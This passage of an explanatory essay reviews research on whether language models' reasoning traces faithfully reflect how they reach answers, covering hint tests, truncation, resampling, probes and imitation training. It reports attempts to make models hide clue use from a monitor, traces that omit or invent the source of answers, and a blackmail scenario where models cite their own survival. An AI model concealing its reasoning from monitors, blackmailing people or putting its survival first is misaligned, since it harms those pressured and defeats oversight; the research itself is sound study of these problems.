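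The model became more likely to give the hinted answer as it received more of the trace, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". These traces help determine the answer but omit what slanted them, much as a student might honestly say that his mother used Tide without knowing why he had thought of it just then. A low rate of acknowledging the hint therefore doesn't measure how much of the reasoning is merely performed.

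Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces omit the hint only because they are incomplete. They drew many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent with 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models. The chance can be high across 16 traces even if a single trace rarely mentions the hint. If each trace had an independent 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 81 per cent of the time.

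### Hints too easy to need words

A model may also leave a hint out of its trace because it can use the hint without writing out any reasoning. METR argues that this is true of most hints in these tests, since a model doesn't have to work anything out to use "The answer is A". Korbak and colleagues argue that models must write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. If so, a hint that takes several steps to decipher should leave those steps in the trace.

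To test it, METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software log that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR measured how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B could decipher each clue without writing a reasoning trace. It then attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed on all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

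METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have deciphered the clue without writing a trace. Only three of these runs had traces that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even in those the model may have solved the problem itself. The three clues METR took from Anthropic's evaluation were so easy that every model could use them without writing a trace.

This result depends on a generous standard. In METR's example, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims in its trace to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR accepts this trace under its looser standard because it contains all the arithmetic, even though the model invented the source of the numbers. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even on difficult clues, where they needed the trace and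 so wrote down the calculation.

METR replies that a reader can often detect the use of the clue anyway. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the prompt, and had it judge whether the model that wrote the trace had used a clue. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those without one. It caught about 99 per cent even when the clue was easy. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues, but the resulting traces were so odd that o3 still detected it.

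The test probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The models often ignored the clues, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt that pushed the models to use them. The runs without a clue had different prompts and easier problems, and METR acknowledges that the detector may have benefited from such differences. METR also expects traces to be much less informative about simple influences, such as a job applicant's race, which a model can act on without any written reasoning. Models such as Astra can now do far more without a trace than the models METR tested could.

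### Whether an explanation helps a reader predict

Counting how often a trace mentions the planted cause doesn't include the comparison with a stranger's guess that Nisbett and Wilson required. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison by measuring whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next.

They had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain each one. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would decide about a slightly different patient. It guessed once knowing only the original decision and once after reading the explanation as well. Mayne and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

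$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, its error rate falls from 30 to 21 per cent, and the gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent depending on the model. Most of these explanations were written for the user, but using traces instead led to the same conclusions.

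Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had made the same decision.

| Family of models | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
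| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were reliably better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of what helped the predictor was common knowledge about the task, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The rest need not come from introspection either, because a model's beliefs about what causes heart disease could shape both its explanation and its later decisions without giving it any access to how it reached its first decision.

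Some explanations made prediction worse. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, although under that principle it would have carried on again. The first explanation gave readers no reason to suspect that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

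Mayne and colleagues think hint tests will become less useful as models learn to resist hints, though Young's 12 models still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 per cent of hinted runs on average. A measure of an explanation's predictive value still works when a model ignores hints, because the model's decisions still depend on something. Mayne and colleagues also applied this measure to versions of one open model, Olmo 3, saved during its training. The model's explanations seemed to become more predictive over the later stages, but the researchers could not identify the cause.

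## Does the answer wait for the written steps

Whether a model mentions a planted hint in its trace does not establish whether the trace influenced its answer. To test this, researchers alter the trace or try to determine the model's answer before the trace reaches it.

Ericsson and Simon's multiplication problem can be used as a simple test of whether a model uses its trace. Suppose a model is working out 17 times 45 and writes that 7 times 45 is 315. An experimenter stops it, changes 315 to 325 and lets it continue. The model will answer 775 if it uses the trace, because it adds 450 to 325, and 765 if it gets the product directly from the question.

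An answer of 775 is strong evidence that the model used the written number. An answer of 765 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the steps or may have written a correction before adding. If it wrote a correction, it did use its trace, but an experimenter who looked only at the answer would conclude that it hadn't.

The result also depends on where the experimenter makes the change. If the trace is finished and its last line still gives 765, the model can copy the answer from there. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model reading a completed trace tends to do this instead of going through the steps again. When the researchers interrupted the model after the first step of writing its own trace, it could give fewer than 4 per cent of the answers it eventually got right. The same model can therefore seem to ignore its steps in one test and depend on them in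 another.

### Cutting a trace short

Many later tests follow *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant multiple-choice questions from eight collections and drew 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences. The researchers cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the assistant answer immediately. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

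For each test, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original trace the model had, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it depended more on the trace.

| Questions | Accuracy without and with a trace | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% and 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
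| LogiQA (logic) | 42% and 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% and 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% and 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% and 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra questions, but almost never on the easy science questions. A trace can also influence answers without making them much more accurate, as on the logic questions, where accuracy rose by only one point.

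Lanham and colleagues also found that accuracy did not rise when they replaced the trace with rows of dots, and did not fall when they paraphrased it. So for this model, the benefit came from the trace's meaning, not from the extra tokens or a code hidden in the wording.

Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight collections, writing a trace changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. The researchers then varied the difficulty by having models add between 2 and 16 numbers. The trace mattered less when the problem was easier or the model was larger.

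These models are old and their traces very brief, but the method is still in use. Its main weakness is that a forced answer shows only what the model would answer if stopped at that point. A model that would guess B at the start and also answers B at the end may have used the steps in between to check whether B was right.

### Testing one step at a time

A trace can contain both steps that matter and steps that don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them. They made the model answer immediately after the step and recorded the probability $p$ of the answer it had given with its full trace. The score is

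$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\,|p_{1,1} - p_{1,0}| + |p_{0,1} - p_{0,0}|\,\right)$$

The first subscript in each pair is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if the researchers have altered them. The second indicates the same for the step itself. If a step repeats an earlier result, altering it might lower the probability only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the model can still read the result in the earlier steps. But if the earlier steps contain errors, the intact step might raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.70. The score would be 0.255, so the step counts as one the model can use even though it was not strictly needed.

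Most steps score far lower. On competition mathematics, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large Chinese model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 per cent of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, and they were mixed in with steps that had large effects. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, which shows that the model could do without many of them at once.

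However, a sentence that sets up a useful calculation further on can score close to zero, because the model has to answer straight after that sentence.

Altered text may also have little effect because the model treats it as foreign. Macar and colleagues studied this in scenarios where a model can threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences into the trace that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand or took them from other traces, and got the rest by having the model continue its own trace many times and choosing a continuation with the desired meaning. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby text 24.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for the model's own. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. So when a model ignores an experimenter's correction,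 it may still be using the sentences it writes itself.

### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided foreign text altogether. They cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in. To measure the sentence's importance, they compared the two sets of final answers, counting only the runs in which the model had replaced the sentence with one that meant something different:

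$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, and $A$ and $A'$ are the answers with and without the original. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are the same.

One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the first digit needs only three and the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal. It gets 419,430, works out that this takes 19 binary digits, and later explains why 20 was wrong.

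When the model continued freely from each point, its chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer misses this, because at sentence 13 the model has chosen a method but not yet calculated anything. Across the study, calculations seemed to matter most when answers were forced, whereas sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step seemed to matter more when the model continued freely. A calculation may change the answer the model would give at that moment, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

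This is good evidence that some sentences steer the rest of the trace, but it doesn't show how common performed reasoning is. Bogdan and colleagues used ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, which excluded the easy problems where a trace is least likely to matter. They also left out every sentence after the point where the model gave the same answer in more than 98 per cent of continuations.

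Removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can restate it a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the trace. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences read like a motive and were easy to remove, but removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had much more effect on the rate.

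### Reading the answer from activations

A probe lets researchers look for a model's eventual answer in its activations without changing the trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple probes on five small models answering yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations at the last token before the trace, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages as a direction, and tested whether a new question's activations pointed more towards "yes" or "no".

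Each probe's score was how often it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were between 0.988 and 1.000 for questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, but only 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction, where a trace usually helped most.

They also compared removing a trace with replacing it with a misleading one. Removing the trace, by putting dots in its place, changed no more than 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism questions, a misleading trace changed more than half of every model's answers. A model may therefore follow a wrong trace even when it doesn't need a trace to answer. In the multiplication test, a model that would have reached 765 without writing anything might likewise answer 775 when the trace contains 325. The altered number would have caused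 that answer, but this wouldn't show that the model had needed the original number.

To check whether the probe had found something that affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. This often reversed the answer, and the trace changed to fit. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Adding a random direction also reversed some answers, but fewer. The experiment shows that the probe's direction can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the answer was fixed before the trace began, because the researchers kept adding the direction at every token.

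*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a model's decision to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes detect the decision before the model wrote the first token of the trace. Altering the model's activations reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often justified the new decision.

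### Reasoning Theater

Boppana and colleagues compared probes with two other methods on much larger models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a trace, they tried to learn the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations so far. It had to learn which tokens to give weight to, because a probe that looked at a single token did little better than chance.
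- They cut the trace and forced the model to choose an option.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer. It could say that there was not enough to tell, so it had less reason to solve the question itself.

If the probe or the forced answer is usually right long before the text reveals anything, the model is writing as though the question were still open. Boppana and colleagues measured this with a performativity rate, the difference between how fast two methods gain accuracy over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent while the text reader's rises from 20 to 95, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.75, and the rate is 0.60.

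The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

| Model and questions | Rate using the probe | Rate using forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

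On the recall questions, the probe could often read R1's final answer from the start, but on the science questions the internal answer and the text developed together. GPT-OSS's rate also fell on the harder questions, but only by about half. A low rate does not mean that the text reveals everything the probe can read. The rate compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe stayed ahead of the text by the same amount throughout.

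When asked what people had meant by "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90 per cent confidence since before the trace began. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right for Python 2. R1 then noted the difference between the versions in its trace, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed.

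Boppana and colleagues also looked at sentences in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. If these were only a style of writing, they should be about as common when the model already has a settled answer. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, against 0.045 in the others, which is some evidence that the moments tend to go with real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's summary that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts of belief is too strong, because the confident traces still had nearly half as many per step.

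The timing was less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after the probe's prediction had shifted, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the written change seemed to come before the internal one. These patterns depended on how Boppana and colleagues defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead. A trace that contains backtracking is therefore more likely to be genuine as a whole, but the model's internal answer may not have changed at the sentence where it backtracks.

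Model size had the same effect as in the earlier study by Lanham and colleagues. Among R1 and four smaller models trained on its outputs, the larger models' answers to MMLU questions were generally easier to read early. Whether a model performs its reasoning thus seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model, as one would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument about long computations.

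Even a trace that is needed can be longer than necessary. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80 per cent, R1 kept 97 per cent of its performance on GPQA-Diamond and used half as many tokens. On MMLU, with a threshold of 95 per cent, it also kept 97 per cent of its performance and used 68 per cent fewer tokens.

### Timing across nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal answer with the written text after every step, in nine open models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output calculation to its activations and gives a probability for each possible next token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether that answer had already appeared in the trace. Internal commitment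 and the trace agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps on average, ranging from 4.4 to 91.6 per cent depending on the model and the problems.

Li and colleagues classified 58.0 per cent of 168,302 mismatches as confabulated steps, which they interpret as cases where the answer had settled internally but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. To test whether such steps mattered, they cut the trace at one of them and forced an answer. The model was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut at a random step. But they had chosen steps where the correct answer was very probable, so a random step is a poor comparison. The difference was 2.8 points when they compared against a step one or two places away. On competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, that difference was close to zero.

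A corruption test replaced a confabulated step with text from another problem and left the rest of the trace unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Replacing a nearby step or a random one lowered it by about 2 points. This supports the view that the models were not using the confabulated steps, though replacing almost any single step did little harm. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so on those puzzles the models were using at least some of the steps that the method had marked as confabulated.

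The study also compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions of the same size and design that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. If learning to write long reasoning traces meant that models settled on their answers only after writing the steps, agreement should rise. Agreement went from 72.4 to 71.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters, from 50.1 to 55.7 at 14 billion, and from 66.3 to 55.7 at 32 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion came from one set of problems. Without that set, the difference was 1.2 points.

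The kind of mismatch changed more than the amount. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, confabulated steps fell from 57.6 to 37.4 per cent of mismatches, while strong contradictions between the internal answer and the text rose from 7.1 to 28.9 per cent. Someone checking the trained model only for pointless deliberation might therefore miss the contradictions, which are a more serious problem. The two models have the same network design, but comparing them can't show which part of the training caused the change.

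### Whether an early answer is a decision

Reading an answer early in the trace does not show that the model has settled on it. R1's answer to the Python question was also readable early, but the trace overturned it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to Boppana and colleagues. In its experiments, the answer a model would give if asked usually became stably correct only near the end of the trace. A probe may find information that the model is not yet using to choose an answer, or that later steps will outweigh.

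A probe may also pick up features of the question that merely correlate with a certain answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) checked for this in models that decide whether to act or abstain. Predictions of the decision from the text alone scored 0.631, where 0.5 is chance. Probes scored only slightly higher through the first three-quarters of the trace, at 0.64 to 0.68, then reached 0.976 at the end, when the activations may simply have contained what the model had just written.

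*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tried to reproduce the early readings on MMLU-Redux with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe's accuracy was 29.4 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent for always guessing the most common answer letter. By the end, it was 91.5 per cent. This is weak evidence against the original result, because one of the experiment's controls failed and the probe used only 64 tokens at a time. Boppana and colleagues had also found that answers became readable later in models of this size than in R1.

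A better criterion is whether an answer stays the same through the rest of the trace. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer after each step and typically found a sharp shift from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the end. Stopping at that shift shortened traces by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy. These results counter the objection that early answers are provisional, but they also suggest that the steps before the shift may have helped produce the answer.

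Later steps might still serve as checks. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has checked it, even though the second attempt changed nothing. Likewise, removing a model's check will seldom affect an answer that was already right. In the corruption test by Li and colleagues, a check that found no mistake would therefore look just like an empty step.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a written check by introducing a mistake for the check to catch. Zhao and colleagues altered the numbers in the earlier steps and left a correct checking step in place. Sometimes the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it ignored the check and answered wrongly. Some written checks are therefore real and others only performed, even when they read alike. Text written after a first answer can also change that answer, for better or worse. When Li and colleagues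 had models verify their work after finishing a trace, accuracy rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B on 40 questions from GPQA-Diamond, but fell from 87.5 to 65 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA.

Another weakness of the nine-model study is that it measures commitment by the probability of the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong one. It also counts a step as agreement when the correct answer is neither probable nor written down. This may explain much of Llama 3.1 8B's 77.9 per cent agreement on GPQA-Diamond, where it got none of the 40 questions right before verification.

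The label "confabulated" has a similar problem, because it applies to any step where the text and the probability disagree and the probability barely changes. That includes a step where the trace has already stated the answer and the probability of writing it again stays low. About 85 per cent of confabulated steps came from traces in which the model had not committed at least two steps before the text did. Li and colleagues take this to mean that empty steps are not just a result of early commitment. It also makes it doubtful that 58.0 per cent of mismatches came after the model had internally settled on its answer. The figures from Boppana and colleagues are more convincing here, because their methods predict whatever answer the model finally gives, right or wrong.

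Poor agreement in timing can also occur when a model depends on its trace. On ProsQA, which tests finding a path through a network of facts, models were almost never right without a trace and more than 94 per cent right with one. Yet agreement in timing was below 37 per cent for all nine models. The first few written steps may have been enough to find the path, and the rest may have added nothing.

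## Training on examples of human-style reasoning

Imitation training, which makes each token of an example trace and answer more probable, may be one reason why some of a model's written steps have no effect on its answer. For a question $q$, trace tokens $s_t$ and answer tokens $a_j$, the loss in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid q, s_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_j \log p(a_j \mid q, s, a_{<j})$$

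Training lowers the loss. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and an answer to just a few, so most of the loss usually comes from the wording of the trace.

### What the loss leaves out

Suppose a training example shows 17 × 45 worked out as 315, then 450, then the answer 765. One model might add the two written numbers to get the answer, while another computes the product internally without using them. If the two models assign identical probabilities to the example's tokens, they have the same loss. Changing the 315 and seeing whether the answer changes would distinguish them, but the loss doesn't measure this.

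Imitation can still teach a model to use its trace. If adding two numbers already written in the trace is easier than multiplying in a single pass, the model can predict the answer more easily by using them. This incentive is weak on questions the model can already answer directly. A flawed example can even reward ignoring the trace. If the trace wrongly gives 325 but the final answer is still 765, a model that ignores the trace will have a lower loss than one that follows it. Developers who check only the final answers of their examples will miss such errors.

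### Where the examples come from

Developers can pay people to write worked solutions, but this is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce most of its own examples. They showed it about ten worked traces and had it answer thousands of questions in the same style. They kept the traces that led to right answers, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The method approximates reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, whose gradient is

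$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the model's trace and answer, and $y_i$ is the right answer. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so it removes every trace that ends in a wrong answer and treats the rest alike. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5 per cent on a test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

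When the model failed a question, Zelikman and colleagues told it the right answer and had it write a trace that led to that answer, a step they call "rationalization". One of their prompts contains a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. According to the accompanying trace, the answer should be a place for groceries, and a grocery cart makes the most sense. The researchers deleted the hint before training on such traces, so the model appeared to have reached the answer without it.

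In these examples, the writer starts from the outcome and finds a plausible reason for it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did. A model that has already worked out the answer can also more easily predict a trace that argues for that answer from the first line. Rationalization might therefore encourage performed reasoning, though Zelikman and colleagues didn't test for this.

Many developers now use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several public collections of such traces, including s1K and OpenThoughts. The stronger model doesn't always write them while solving the problem. In one experiment in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a short summary of the steps that explain the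 answer. They told it to begin with "Okay,", which makes the explanation open like someone starting to think.

### Solutions written for a reader

Human-written solutions seldom record the thinking that produced them. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) points out that people usually write a solution after they have found it, and often put the conclusion before the steps that support it. A reasoning model, by contrast, might find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then that another two are, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

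Du and colleagues asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in detail. They revised the solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait...", then adding simple special cases, and finally putting the steps in the order in which someone might have discovered them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on any of the four versions solved only 3.9 to 5.5 per cent of a set of competition problems. The same model solved 19.3 per cent when trained instead on 50 traces of similar length by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.

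The volunteers wrote solutions rather than thinking aloud, and even the last version was a reconstruction, so this result doesn't show that human thinking is poor training material. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' varied styles also made the solutions harder to learn from. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that human-written traces worked better as training examples after a language model had paraphrased them, so unfamiliar wording may account for some of the difference.

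Adding the mannerisms of thinking aloud did not help much. Du and colleagues told an ordinary model to write as a person would think, with doubts, corrections and remarks like "Hmm, let me see". Training on 2,499 of the resulting traces raised accuracy to only 12.3 per cent. Removing the ten most common such phrases from the QwQ traces hardly changed accuracy, which was 18.7 per cent.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's imitation of thinking aloud with 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with a tutoring program. The model received a student's previous remark and had to continue as a novice would. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model offered to lay the problem out step by step and then worked through the whole solution. Its continuations were longer than the students' own next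 remarks and much closer in meaning to what had come before. Giving the model more information about the problem made its continuations more coherent.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students, putting their average chance of getting the next step right at 69 per cent, or 83 per cent with the extra information, when they succeeded only about 36 per cent of the time. Borchers and colleagues blame training data full of expert solutions, which leave out confusion and the limits of working memory. They did not test that explanation, and the model was simulating a student rather than solving problems itself. Still, the study is a reason not to treat a fluent imitation of thinking aloud as a think-aloud report.

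### Mazes with somebody else's trace

If a model learns from what its examples say, training it on traces that have nothing to do with their questions should do little good. *Beyond Semantics* tested this with models of about 380 million parameters that had learned nothing except how to find paths through mazes. The example traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

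$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$, and $h(n)$ is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. The trace records each cell as the algorithm adds it to its list or finishes with it. A program can replay a trace and reject it at the first illegal step.

Some models were trained on 500,000 mazes with correct traces, while others were trained on the same mazes and correct paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze.

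| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Accuracy after correct traces | Valid traces among those correct answers | Accuracy after swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | No loops | 79.9% | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| No loops | Long corridors | 54.0% | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.0% | – | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Caves | 62.1% | 85.2% | 95.4% |

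The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they usually did about as well as the other models or better. A model trained on the loop-free mazes without any traces solved only 10.0 per cent of them, so writing a trace helped greatly even when it described the wrong maze. The extra tokens may have let the network do more computation, as rows of dots can, or they may have worked as the learned addition to the prompt that Kambhampati and colleagues propose.

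Consistency among the traces seemed to matter more than their truth. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces approached 100 per cent.

Outcome rewards did not reliably make the traces more valid. The researchers took the model trained on correct traces of mazes with scattered walls and trained it further, rewarding correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct answers that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. For the model trained on loop-free mazes, that share rose by about one percentage point.

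Validity is a strict standard because one illegal step makes a long trace invalid. Even a faithful trace can contain mistakes. But a trace that describes a different maze can't be an accurate account of how the model solved the one it was given.

### Checking every step of a word problem

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, ran a similar test on artificial school mathematics problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than that. The trace names each quantity and computes it from earlier ones, so the marsh has 3 + 18 = 21 manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round after 22 and 21 + 18 = 16. A program checks the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities. If a step should use the number of salivary glands but uses the number of manatees, it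 fails even if both numbers are 21.

The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. For a model trained only on valid traces, the share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 per cent at 15 operations to 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23.

About half of the invalid traces that led to correct answers at 23 operations had no error that a reader could find without checking the problem. Their arithmetic was right, but nearly all of them used a wrong quantity somewhere. In most cases the wrong quantity happened to give the same value as the right one, or a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are probably more common here than in ordinary mathematics because only 23 values are possible.

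Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In some, they scrambled the tokens of the first sentences and left the rest readable.

| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
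| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the models trained on scrambled or swapped traces wrote a trace that passed the check. With the first 30 per cent of sentences scrambled, the model still did far better on 15-operation problems than one with no trace, so an invalid trace can help. But the scrambled sentences kept their names and numbers, and the later steps, which depend on more earlier results, stayed intact.

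The swapped traces are a clearer case of performed reasoning. The model solved most of the short problems while writing solutions to different ones, and it would have done slightly better with no trace. On long problems, its accuracy was close to the roughly 15 per cent a model would get by always answering zero.

A trace can also appear well planned because the training examples were well planned. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on these problems computed only the quantities they needed, and took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of a problem but changed the question to ask for an intermediate quantity. The model sometimes computed quantities it no longer needed, and 89 to 97 per cent of these were steps towards the answer to the original question. When the researchers trained a model on traces that computed every quantity, 40 per cent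 of its traces for 15-operation problems contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9 per cent after the usual training.

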